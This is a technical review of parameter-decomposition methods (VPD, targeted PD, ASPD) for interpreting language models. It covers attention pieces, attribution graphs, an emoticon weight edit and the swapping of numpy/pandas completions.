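On GPT-2 small, the outside test supports Bushnaq and colleagues. VPD scored well below the transcoder without the threshold and matched it with the threshold. On the two larger models, VPD scored close to chance (0.20) with or without the threshold. Its pieces also overlapped more than the transcoder's. On Gemma, two VPD pieces shared an average of 44% of the tokens they responded to, compared with 10% for the transcoder.

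Cao and colleagues then tested whether the pieces were useful for editing. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, picked one of its latents, and removed the pieces that seemed to affect that latent most. For the transcoders, the effect was 2.5 to 4.3 times as concentrated on the chosen latent as when they removed random pieces. For VPD, it was no more concentrated than with random pieces, even on GPT-2 small. Using an autoencoder to define the target probably favours methods based on activations, but that alone doesn't explain why VPD did no better than removing random pieces.

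Poor tuning might explain VPD's poor performance on the larger models. VPD usually needs retuning for a new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same loss weights on all three. They also aimed for 32 active pieces in a single matrix, while the original decomposition averaged eight or nine. Their version that adjusted the penalty automatically during training also performed poorly on the larger models, which makes a badly chosen penalty a less likely explanation. The learning rates and the size of the scoring network remain untested as explanations.

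Their transcoders were unusual too. Each one replaced a single matrix instead of a whole MLP layer, and Cao and colleagues point out that such a transcoder has almost the same form as a parameter decomposition. If latent $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, the output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\, u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if the latent is active and 0 otherwise. This is also the output of a matrix split into rank-one pieces with most of them switched off. What the transcoder lacks is any requirement that its pieces add up to the matrix or that the inactive ones can be left partly on. *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc* proposes bringing the methods closer from the other direction, by starting a transcoder from several slightly altered copies of the MLP's own weights. Its author hasn't tested the idea.

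Cao and colleagues tried adding the missing requirements to their transcoders one at a time. Penalising any gap between the pieces and the original matrix lowered the intruder score from 0.54 to 0.45 on GPT-2 small and from 0.60 to 0.36 on Qwen. Switching inactive pieces on at random during training lowered the scores to 0.18 and 0.22 respectively, which is about chance.

This could mean that pieces that survive removal in any combination are harder to interpret than pieces that only reproduce a layer's output. But the opposite experiment gave mixed results. When Cao and colleagues dropped the removal losses from a version of VPD that also had to reproduce the matrix's output directly, the intruder score rose slightly on the larger models, from 0.25 to 0.30 on Gemma and from 0.24 to 0.27 on Qwen, but fell from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 small. They still think the removal requirement is valuable,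 partly because it prevents feature splitting, but doubt that training can produce pieces that satisfy it in a large model.

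## Tracing and editing behaviour with weight components

Bushnaq and colleagues investigated what the subcomponents of the 67-million-parameter model do by examining how they direct attention, tracing a few predictions from input to output, and changing one behaviour by hand. Several individual subcomponents had a clear effect on the model. But each traced prediction depended on about 150 subcomponents, and the researchers explain only a few of them.

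### Attention behaviours that span several heads

Besides the query, key and value matrices, an attention layer has an output matrix, which adds the information the heads have collected to the attending token's activations. This model has six heads per layer, and each head uses its own block of all four matrices.

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a network can divide one job among several heads. According to Goodfire, no earlier method could automatically find computations divided this way. VPD decomposes the whole weight matrix at once, so a single component can contain weights for all six heads.

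To decide how much a token $x$ attends to an earlier token $y$, a head takes the dot product of the query of $x$ and the key of $y$. The query and key matrices are both sums of rank-one pieces, so multiplying them out gives a sum over pairs, each with one query piece $c$ and one key piece $c'$. The score in head $h$ is

$$s^h(x, y) = \sum_{c,\,c'} \big(V_{Q,c} \cdot x\big)\,\big(U^h_{Q,c} \cdot R_\tau U^h_{K,c'}\big)\,\big(V_{K,c'} \cdot y\big)$$

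The vectors $V$ are the pieces' reading directions, and $U^h$ is the part of a writing direction that belongs to head $h$. $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. The first factor is the query piece's response to $x$, and the last is the key piece's response to $y$. The middle factor depends only on the weights, the head and the distance. If the three factors are 2, 0.5 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the middle factor is 0.1 in another head, the same pair adds 0.6 there.

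In the second layer, 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces stayed alive, forming 720 query-key pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues first compared the middle factors to find pairs that could matter, then looked at what those pairs contributed on particular texts.

Many language models have a head that attends mainly to the previous token. In this model, it is head 1 of the second layer (counting from 0), which gives that token about 60% of its attention. Several other heads in the layer attend less strongly to recent tokens. The largest query piece, number 316, and the largest key piece, number 329, are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. In several heads, their middle factor is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, as expected if the pair produced this behaviour.

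To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues removed query pieces from the model and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference. This shows that the behaviour depends on piece 316, but not that it depends on key piece 329, because removing piece 316 also eliminates the other 47 pairs that include it. In a more specific test on individual texts, subtracting the 316–329 pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated the attention to recent tokens. Together, the two tests are good evidence that one pair of pieces produces this behaviour across several heads.

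The heads involved may collect different information from the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the activations that each head reads from and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. The parts that the heads write to overlap slightly more than random. The differences from the random baseline were small, and the researchers call this evidence weak. One possible reason for using several heads is that each can read only 128 of the 768 dimensions.

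Piece 316 also works with key piece 119, which is important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the most recent of these boundary tokens, and different heads attend different distances back. This could help the model close brackets or continue a list.

In a third example, query piece 308 responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". A query piece can affect the output only by changing attention, so it needs a matching key piece on an earlier token. Bushnaq and colleagues found two such key pieces, one for "it" and another mainly for "there". The matching is crude, and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

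All three examples come from the second layer, which has far fewer live pieces than any other. Bushnaq and colleagues say in an appendix that this layer's decomposition may be "somewhat pathological", because its MLP pieces interact unusually often. The removal tests still show that piece 316 has a real effect. But the small number of attention pieces, which made the analysis manageable, may not be typical of a good decomposition.

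### How an attribution graph works

A prediction usually depends on subcomponents in several layers, so explaining it requires tracing how they influence one another. Bushnaq and colleagues do this with attribution graphs, like those other researchers have drawn for cross-layer transcoders. Each node is a subcomponent at a particular token, and each connection has a number that estimates how much one node influences the other.

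Let $a_c$ be the reading of piece $c$, the dot product of its reading direction with the activations entering its matrix. The attribution from an earlier piece $c'$ to a later piece $c$ is

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}$$

The first factor is the rate at which the later reading changes with the earlier one. The second is the earlier reading itself, and the third is the earlier piece's causal importance, which removes unneeded pieces from the graph. The asterisk means the calculation blocks influence through other pieces, leaving only the direct effect.

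Suppose piece A has a reading of 2, and piece B's reading is four times A's, or 8. A later piece C has a reading of 3A + 2B, or 22. Raising A by 1 would raise C by 11, of which 3 is direct and 8 comes through B. Attribution uses only the direct rate, so if A and B both have an importance of 1, A's attribution to C is 3 × 2 = 6 and B's is 2 × 8 = 16. The graph shows A's indirect influence as a separate connection from A to B.

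Even a short text usually activates hundreds of pieces, many of them irrelevant to the prediction under study. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore prune the graph by training a new set of importance scores for one text while keeping the pieces fixed. The loss rewards a high probability for one chosen token at one position and penalises high scores. Only pieces that the original scores marked as needed somewhere in the text can stay in the graph.

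Bushnaq and colleagues prune in two ways. The first tests the new scores with random masks and with harmful masks found by a search, much as VPD does in training. The second uses the scores themselves as masks. Sharing masks across many inputs would keep the search from exploiting noise, but this isn't possible with only one text. They therefore let the search control only the pieces that the original scores marked as needed on that text, and mask the rest at random.

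### The princess and the prince

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". This requires predicting a pronoun and using the fact that the word before "lost" is "princess". The table shows the probability that the pruned networks give the correct pronoun, both in this sentence and in "The prince lost his crown", where the original model gives "his" a probability of 0.512.

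| Sentence and pruning method | Pieces | Scores as masks | Random masks | Harmful masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, scores as masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Princess, random and harmful masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince, random and harmful masks | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Bushnaq and colleagues worked backwards from "her" in the 150-piece graph and described the two pathways with the largest attributions. The first starts at "princess", which activates two pieces in the first layer's MLP. One of them is also active on female names and text about women. In the fourth layer, a value piece picks up this information and attention carries it to "lost", where an output piece raises the probability of "her". The query and key pieces are active almost everywhere, so the information seems to travel through the layer's ordinary attention to the previous token.

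The second pathway starts at "lost". Pieces in the first layer respond to verbs, and two pieces in the third layer's MLP then make a pronoun more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the last of these as predicting object pronouns. That seems too narrow, because the pathway also appears in the graph for "The prince lost his crown", where "his" is possessive.

The removal tests support this account of the first pathway. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pathway's output piece from the full model, the top prediction changed from "her" to "his". The piece therefore affects the pronoun's gender, but the model still predicts a pronoun without it.

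The graph for the prince sentence shares 95 of the princess graph's 150 pieces at the same positions, but not the pieces that carry femaleness. Pruning with the scores as masks again leaves only six pieces. Four of them form a pathway from "prince" to "his", but these are active in female contexts too, though less often than in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise. As evidence, they ran the princess sentence with only the six pieces from the prince graph, and the model predicted "his". Removing the output piece from the full model provides better evidence for this, since it doesn't rely on a six-piece network.

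### What a six-piece circuit leaves out

The six pieces in the smaller princess graph match the strongest parts of the two pathways almost exactly. With only these pieces, the model also predicts "her" in a similar sentence, "The lady lost her crown", with a probability of 0.895, although random masks lower this to 0.275. The six pieces give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, but this does not show that they perform the whole computation or that the rest of the model only interferes.

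Their high score is partly due to the pruning loss, which keeps falling as the probability of "her" approaches 1 and so favours dropping pieces that support other words. The 150-piece graph has the same bias, which explains how it can reach 1.000 when the full model gives only 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues mention another version of the loss that preserves the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A graph pruned with that loss should match the model's actual uncertainty more closely, but they don't report one for this sentence.

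The six pieces raise the probability of "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that would predict something else. In the full model, other pieces presumably do that. The search for harmful masks can switch on pieces that favour a different word and leave off the ones that oppose them, as with the cancelling pieces A and B described earlier. The probability of "her" then falls below 0.0005. Pruning with random masks alone doesn't solve the problem, since it produced a graph of 14 pieces for which the probability also fell below 0.0005.

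The six-piece network probably moves information differently from the full model. It contains no query or key pieces, so every attention score should be zero and each head should attend equally to "The", "princess" and "lost". Information about the princess can still reach "lost" this way, whereas the full model appears to carry it through previous-token attention.

Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects a large share of published work on circuits. In much of that work, researchers look for a small set of parts that can reproduce a behaviour when everything else is masked. The princess result is a good reason to doubt that the parts outside such a set are irrelevant. But it comes from a few short texts in one small model, and the team didn't repeat the test on circuits published by others. Those circuits often consist of whole heads or neurons, and researchers remove the other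 parts in different ways.

The 150-piece graph isn't complete either. A search of only four steps lowers the probability of "her" from 1.000 to 0.443, below the full model's 0.586. Some pieces in the graph may also not help predict the pronoun. The search works on a single text, so they may be there only because removing them would let the search exploit noise. Bushnaq and colleagues think all 150 probably play some part, since pruning would otherwise have dropped them, but they don't try to explain the whole graph.

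### Closing an angle bracket

The test comparing the two princess graphs used harmful masks, which gave the larger graph an advantage because only its pruning had included them. A second case allows a fairer check, because Bushnaq and colleagues also removed the relevant pieces from the full model.

In the text `< u , v >`, the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". To predict it, the model has to carry forward information about the opening bracket. The graph pruned with harmful masks has 158 pieces, while the one that uses the scores as masks has 14. The main pathways that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in the smaller graph bypass the second layer's attention.

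In the full model, however, the second layer's attention is essential to the prediction. Removing the output pieces that the larger graph lists for it at "v" lowers the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the same pieces from the 158-piece graph. With the scores as masks, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as if the second layer's attention didn't matter. Under harmful masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that circuits need to pass a test with harmful masks, though it covers only one prediction.

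The larger graph also shows two attention layers working in sequence. In the second layer, "v" receives information about the opening bracket, partly through the previous-token pair and partly through the pair that attends to punctuation. This information helps activate a query piece in the third layer, which then directs attention to opening brackets and similar marks. The third layer's attention seems to identify the kind of bracket. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed its output pieces at "v", the probability of an angle bracket fell to 0.02, but the probability of a closing parenthesis rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

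Two MLP pieces, one in the third layer and one in the fourth, have the largest attributions to the closing angle bracket. Removing one of them from the full model lowers the bracket's probability to 0.243 or 0.158, depending on which is removed. Removing both lowers it to 0.046, and the model predicts other closing marks instead. So these pieces help the model predict an angle bracket in particular, while other parts lead it to predict some kind of closing mark.

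A large effect from removing a piece doesn't always show that the piece has a specific role. Removing one output piece in the fourth layer's attention ruins the prediction, but removing all the others listed for that layer only lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece mainly sets the typical size of the activations, which many later pieces depend on. Removing it would presumably harm many other predictions.

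### Influence is not computation

An attribution graph shows how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular text. Even a complete one would not be a full explanation, because one can't use it to calculate the model's output. A computational graph would give a rule for calculating each node from the nodes before it, so one could run it on a new input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their goal is a computational graph and that they haven't produced one.

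A single neuron can illustrate the difference. Suppose it computes ReLU(a + b − 5), where a and b come from two pieces. If both are 3, the output is 1, and a small increase in either raises the output by the same amount, so the attributions are 3 and 3. Yet removing a would lower the output by only 1. If both are 2, the output and both attributions are 0. Neither pair of attributions shows that the neuron responds only when a + b exceeds 5.

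The connections in these graphs depend on gradient attributions, although VPD doesn't use them to score the pieces. As with APD, these attributions can underestimate an influence that passes through softmax. The removal tests on the princess and bracket sentences don't depend on gradients, so they are more reliable than the sizes of the connections.

Finding the rule should be fairly easy for the query, key and value matrices and the first MLP matrix, which are four of the six matrices in each layer. Their input is a sum of earlier pieces' outputs, apart from a step that rescales the activations. The rule should be harder to find for the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix, because they come after a nonlinearity. In an MLP, each neuron may combine many pieces of the first matrix before its nonlinearity, and each piece of the second matrix takes input from many neurons. In the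 worst case, every piece would interact with every other.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a rough estimate of how often this happens. For two pieces $c$ and $c'$ of the first MLP matrix, they calculate

$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |U_{i,c}|\,|U_{i,c'}|}{\sum_i |U_{i,c}|^2} \times \frac{\sum_t |g_{t,c}\,a_{t,c}|\,|g_{t,c'}\,a_{t,c'}|}{\sum_t |g_{t,c}\,a_{t,c}|^2}$$

The first fraction measures whether the two pieces write to the same neurons $i$. The second measures whether both are important and have large readings on the same tokens $t$. A piece scores 1 with itself. Suppose the first piece writes to three neurons with weights 2, 1 and 0, and the second with weights 0, 1 and 2. They overlap on one neuron, so the first fraction is 1/5. If the second piece is active on half of the tokens where the first is important, with equally large readings, the second fraction is 1/2. The score is their product,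 0.1.

In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores were between pieces that the clustering method had grouped together, and many others involved a few pieces that interacted with nearly everything. If this pattern holds more widely, researchers could study most groups separately and treat the few highly connected pieces as special cases. The second layer had many more interactions, so Bushnaq and colleagues suspect its decomposition is faulty.

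They also give a theoretical reason to expect few interactions. If a network uses the same MLP to locate the Eiffel Tower and to count months, a strong interaction between the two circuits could make both answers wrong, so training should discourage it. They suspect that VPD adds to this effect because it looks for pieces that can be removed in any combination, which is hard if many of them interact.

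The measurements are preliminary. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and note that it doesn't show how much an interaction affects the model's output. It also compares only two pieces at a time, so it can't show whether many weak interactions add up to a large effect on one neuron. A low score is encouraging, but nobody has yet used the pieces to write down what any of these MLP layers computes.

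### Rewriting how emoticons end

One can edit a model without fully understanding its computation. It may be enough to know when a component is active and what it writes. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model end every emoticon with the letter "o", as in the surprised face ":o". Colons also appear in ordinary text, so the edit had to depend on whether the model recognised the start of an emoticon.

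In the second MLP matrix of the third layer, they found six pieces that were active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere, even on the same character in other contexts. They picked one of these pieces, $U_c V_c^\top$, kept its reading direction $V_c$ and replaced its writing direction. The new weight matrix is

$$W' = W - \left(U_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right) V_c^\top$$

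Here $u_o$ is the direction in the activations that makes the model predict "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting $U_c V_c^\top$ removes the old piece, and the other term adds a new one that writes along $-u_o$. The minus sign is needed because this piece has a negative reading on emoticons. With a reading of −4 and $\alpha = 3$, the new piece adds 12 units along $u_o$.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank change to a weight matrix, and applied LoRA to the same matrix. Each training example was a token on which the emoticon piece was important, plus the 20 tokens on each side. The training rewarded the model for predicting "o" after the emoticon's first character and penalised changes to its predictions elsewhere in the example. They used either 10 or 947 examples and varied the strength of the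 penalty.

Each method was judged by how strongly the model predicted "o" and by its side effects, measured as KL divergence from the original model's predictions. Side effects were measured both on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon token and on tokens from the whole dataset for which the emoticon piece was unimportant. LoRA with 10 examples diverged less than the hand edit on the surrounding tokens, which it had trained on, but more on the wider dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA diverged less on both.

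The hand edit therefore beat fine-tuning in only one of the four comparisons. Goodfire says the edit's side effects were about as low as those of fine-tuning, acknowledges a gap in performance, and stresses that the edit needed no training. That is true of the edit itself, but finding the piece required decomposing the model first. The fine-tuning also benefited from the decomposition, because Bushnaq and colleagues used the piece's importance scores to find the examples.

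The evaluation used the same scores to identify which tokens were emoticons, so failing to change emoticons that the piece missed would not lower the edit's measured success. If the piece was important on some other text, an unwanted "o" there could count as a success. The researchers' examples suggest that the piece follows emoticons closely, but an independent list of emoticons would make a better test.

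Bushnaq and colleagues chose the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted only to emoticons, and they call the example "cherry picked". The edit shows that at least one piece is specific enough to rewrite, but not how many others are. The researchers expect hand edits to be most useful when labelled examples are hard to get, or when someone needs to understand exactly what an edit changes.

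Bushnaq and colleagues also used the first editing technique they tried. They propose two alternatives but don't report testing either. The first is to add a different direction to the matrix. The one they added may cause unwanted side effects as it passes through the layer between the edited matrix and the output, and another might still raise the probability of "o" while disturbing that layer less. The second is to fine-tune the model but allow changes only along the reading or writing directions of chosen pieces, which could combine the accuracy of LoRA with a clearer account of what changed.

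## Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

The emoticon edit changed one piece, but finding that piece required decomposing the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that decomposing a model on a subset of its data might take much less computation, though it would miss every piece the subset doesn't use. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey presented a method for this, targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), in a paper accepted by a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used tPD to recover the pieces of the 67-million-parameter model that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. The rest of the model is left as an unexplained remainder.

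### Two kinds of data and a catch-all

The GPT-2 experiment showed that training on only a few inputs leaves the pieces largely arbitrary in directions those inputs never use. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on both target data, which are the inputs they want to explain, and non-target data, which are ordinary text of the kind the model originally learned from. Each training step uses one batch of each, equal in size.

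They split every weight matrix $W$ into rank-one subcomponents and a catch-all component $\Delta$, which holds whatever the subcomponents leave out:

$$W' = \sum_{i} m_i\, U_i V_i^\top + m_\Delta\, \Delta, \qquad \Delta = W - \sum_{i} U_i V_i^\top$$

The factors $m_i$ and $m_\Delta$ are masks, as in VPD. VPD has a remainder like this too, but it penalises the remainder's size. tPD drops that penalty, so the catch-all can have full rank and contain most of the matrix. The two kinds of data differ mainly in how the masks treat it:

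| | Target data | Non-target data |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-all | Masks can weaken or remove it | Always at full strength |
| Subcomponents | Random and harmful masks, never below the importance score | Random masks, never below the importance score |
| Penalty on importance scores | Normal weight | Double weight |

Training moves the mechanism under study out of the catch-all and into the subcomponents, because the model has to make the right predictions on target data even without the catch-all. Mechanisms needed only for non-target data tend to stay in the catch-all, since it is always on for that data and doesn't count towards the importance penalty.

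The non-target data also determine how the subcomponents respond to other text. Take a layer that multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 5, and let the only target input be (1, 0). A subcomponent that reads from (1, $v$) and writes to (3, 0) gives the correct output, (3, 0), whatever the value of $v$. With target data alone, $v$ could be anything. On the non-target input (0, 1), the correct output is (0, 5), but with the subcomponent's mask at $m$ the layer returns

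$$\big(-3v(1-m),\; 5\big)$$

The error disappears only if $v$ is 0 or the mask is always 1. Keeping the mask at 1 requires an importance score of 1, which the penalty discourages, so training should lead to $v = 0$. The subcomponent then does not respond to the second input, so removing the subcomponent causes no error on that input.

### Checks on toy networks

Vigouroux and Sharkey first tried tPD on the five-feature toy model with an inserted identity matrix. When they targeted only the second feature, they got one subcomponent per matrix. The subcomponents that compress and restore the feature resembled those from a full decomposition, but the one for the identity matrix passed on only the second feature's direction, which is part of a rank-two mechanism. When they targeted three features, they recovered the whole identity matrix.

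The choice of target data therefore affects what a mechanism looks like. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025), an introductory essay, describes a hypothetical network that stores the time of day as the angle of a clock hand and has a mechanism for "3 hours later" that rotates the hand by 45 degrees. If every target text mentioned the same time, tPD would presumably find a piece that turns one hand position into another, and a researcher could mistake a general rotation for a single memorised fact.

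The second toy model was the compressed-computation network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the inputs and recovered exactly three subcomponents in the first matrix. The importance scores stayed low on the other inputs. As few as five starting subcomponents per matrix were enough, compared with at least 100 for a full decomposition, and training converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500. The tPD result agreed with the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this recovering the ground truth, but that is a stronger claim, since how the network works is disputed.

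### Two lines of Python

The first language-model test used the same four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed in full. The target data were two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition used 77 subcomponents.

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran tPD with two random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one in the other run. They report strong agreement, particularly between the reading directions, whereas full decompositions of this model had average similarities of only about 0.5 for each direction. The comparison somewhat favors tPD, because two runs have far less room to disagree about a few activation vectors than about the whole Pile. The two prompts have three tokens each and share the first, so any one matrix receives at most five different vectors.

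They also checked whether decompositions of overlapping targets are consistent. If tPD finds real mechanisms, decomposing both prompts together should give the subcomponents for "numpy" plus those for "pandas". Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 18 had a strong match only in a separate decomposition of the "numpy" prompt, 19 only in one of the "pandas" prompt, and 32 in both. The other eight had no strong match.

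However, 77 is not the number of mechanisms the model uses on these prompts. In the full decomposition, the same two prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that tPD can merge pieces that are always active together. Suppose one piece always writes 2 units along (1, 0) on the target data and another always writes 3 units along (0, 1). A single piece that writes along (2, 3) has the same effect and a lower importance penalty. More varied inputs would separate the two. Part of the gap may also arise because the full decomposition seems to use more pieces per token on these short prompts than on ordinary text. At its average of 205 active pieces per token, six tokens would activate at most about 1,230 different pieces.

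### The CSS submodel

The larger test targeted all the CSS code in the Pile. Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the comments, so that tPD wouldn't pick up mechanisms for plain English, and used ordinary Pile text as non-target data.

| | Full decomposition | CSS only |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents at the start | 38,912 | 6,584 |
| Subcomponents in use at the end | 9,972 | 1,638 |
| Active per token | 205 | 89.6 |
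| Training steps | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Parameters in the scoring network | about 540 million | about 52 million |
| KL divergence under harmful masks | 0.83 (20 search steps) | 0.45 |

Most of the compute saving comes from the shorter training and the smaller scoring network. The 7% figure is an estimate based on counting matrix multiplications, and it covers a single run, excluding tuning. About 14 runs of this size would take as much compute as decomposing the whole model once, so the saving depends on needing only a few targets.

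Vigouroux and Sharkey say their decomposition matches and exceeds the accuracy of the full one, but the two divergences come from different text, and CSS is probably more predictable than the Pile as a whole. A fair comparison would require the full decomposition's performance on CSS, which they don't report.

They then removed the catch-alls and ran the model with only the 1,638 subcomponents. On CSS from The Stack, a large collection of source code, the KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6. If the original's predictions are well calibrated, that is like choosing among 1.8 times as many equally likely tokens. On every other language they tested, the divergence was 2 or more, equivalent to at least seven times as many. The reduced model often defaulted to a single word, such as "the" in English or "count" in Python.

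The result on CSS shows that the submodel keeps much, but not all, of the original model's ability to handle CSS. Its failure on other text is less informative, because the submodel lacks most of the original weights and would fail on English even if its pieces had nothing specifically to do with CSS.

Removing pieces from the intact model tests this more directly. Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't remove all 1,638, because many of them are also active on other text. They listed the ones that were often active on CSS but rarely on the Pile, then inspected them by hand. One helps predict a hyphen after a CSS keyword. It was sometimes active in HTML and Python files, but only where they contained snippets of CSS. Another predicts units such as "px" after a number. A third is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it must depend on more than the spaces.

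Removing any of these three made the model worse at CSS and left its predictions for other languages unchanged, which is good evidence that some pieces are specific to CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey didn't try to remove the model's whole ability to write CSS, which would be harder because so much of that ability relies on shared pieces.

### Erasing and swapping completions

They repeated the "numpy" and "pandas" experiment on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embedding, about the size of GPT-2 small, and found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for "numpy", some only for "pandas" and some for both. Removing the ones specific to a prompt completely suppressed its completion, "np" or "pd", and hardly changed predictions on general text, with a KL divergence below 0.01. When they decomposed this model without non-target data, the subcomponents had the heavy side effects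 described earlier, so the non-target data evidently limits those effects.

In a stricter test, they tried to swap the two completions. They chose one pair of subcomponents in an attention value matrix and another in an MLP matrix, each with one member for "numpy" and one for "pandas". Within each pair, they exchanged the writing directions and left the reading directions alone. They also rescaled the writing directions, because the two members can respond with different strengths. For example, if one responds with strength 2 and the other with strength 4, the first needs the second's writing direction doubled to produce the same output.

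The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. On most tokens of general text, the divergence stayed below 0.1. This is better evidence than accurate predictions under masks, because the training doesn't reward pieces for working after such an exchange. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked the pairs beforehand and tried no others, so this isn't the best of many attempts. But they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case, and that editing a model's knowledge of the world will probably take more work.

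### How strict the faithfulness test is

Vigouroux and Sharkey describe the recovered circuits as mechanistically faithful. But tPD tests fewer combinations of removals than a full decomposition does, because most of the unneeded parts are in the catch-all and each matrix's catch-all has a single mask. The search can weaken everything in a catch-all together, but can't remove one mechanism in it and leave another.

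VPD would mark both cancelling pieces, A and B, from the earlier example as important. But if both are in the same catch-all, they always grow and shrink together, so the output never changes and tPD reports neither. An explanation of a target input could then fail if later combined with an explanation of other inputs that needs only A.

The searches for harmful masks also cover only the target data. On other text, training uses random masks, which catch fewer errors. Vigouroux and Sharkey's removal tests suggest that side effects are small for the pieces they singled out, but they don't report a worst-case search over combinations of pieces on general text.

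The decomposition shows signs of imperfect faithfulness on the target data too. The writing directions in the query and key matrices agreed less well between seeds than the other directions did. A query piece and a key piece can rotate their writing directions by the same angle and still match each other, even though neither matches the original model any longer. Mixing the pieces with the original weights should expose this, since a rotated key no longer fits the original query, but Vigouroux and Sharkey still see the rotation consistently. In the four-layer experiment, they searched for harmful masks only during the last fifth of training, which may have been too late to correct it.

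### What stays hidden in the catch-all

If a model has two mechanisms that do the same job, the importance penalty favours keeping one, and the other ends up in the catch-all. Someone who tried to erase a fact by removing the first mechanism could find that the model still produces it, using the copy in the catch-all. Full decompositions have the same weakness, but their second copy is at least among the pieces someone could examine.

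Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such copies by removing a subcomponent twice, once from the full network and once from the network reduced to its active subcomponents. If the damage is much greater in the reduced network, something in the catch-all or among the inactive subcomponents was probably compensating in the full one. They validated the test on a toy transformer trained to copy a number. During training they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each learned to copy the number alone. tPD missed many of the duplicate pieces, and the test revealed them.

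The test found no hidden copies of the "numpy" and "pandas" pieces in the 12-layer model, but it found preliminary evidence of hidden copies in the CSS decomposition. The test works only for pieces whose removal barely affects the complete model but clearly affects the reduced one, so it can't be used to check most pieces.

tPD also can't reveal mechanisms that the target data never trigger. The CSS submodel has no reason to contain the model's handling of comments, because Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted the comments. For the same reason, someone worried about an unknown harmful behaviour would need inputs that set it off before tPD could find the weights responsible. Researchers don't have to say what task the inputs involve, as they do in most circuit discovery, but they do have to choose the inputs. A full decomposition at least gives such a mechanism a chance to appear as a separate piece,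 provided that the training text triggers it.

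## Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B: weight components tied to activation features

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues tried to extend parameter decomposition to larger models by changing how the pieces are trained. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains the pieces of a weight matrix together with a sparse autoencoder, and each of the autoencoder's latents switches one piece on or off. ASPD's pieces scored well on interpretability tests in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B, where VPD's had scored close to chance. But the experiments covered only one matrix in each model, and ASPD drops the requirements that distinguish parameter decomposition from activation dictionaries.

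### One latent for each piece

The weights alone don't show which of the many possible splits matches what the model does, so Cao and colleagues use the activations to narrow the choice. Ideally, each piece would affect only a few latents, or depend on only a few. They define the effect of piece $c$ on a later latent $i$ as the change in the latent when the piece is off:

$$A^{\text{write}}_{i,c} = a_i(r_t) - a_i(r_t \mid g_{t,c} \leftarrow 0)$$

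Here $a_i$ is the latent's activation, $r_t$ holds the model's activations at token $t$, and $g_{t,c}$ is the piece's importance. The effect of an earlier latent on a piece is the change in the piece's importance when the latent is removed. Training would penalise the sum of all these effects. With 36,864 latents and as many pieces, computing that sum would require about 1.4 billion tests at every training step.

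ASPD avoids the tests by pairing each piece with one latent from the start. The piece is on when its latent is active and off otherwise:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c, \qquad g_{t,c} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_c(r_t) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a piece reads from (1, 0) and writes to (3, 0), and the input is (2, 7). The reading is 2, so the piece adds (6, 0) if its latent is active, whether the latent's value is 0.1 or 10. If the latent is inactive, the piece adds nothing, although its reading is still 2.

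Training minimises two errors with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2 + \lVert r_t - \hat{r}_t \rVert^2$$

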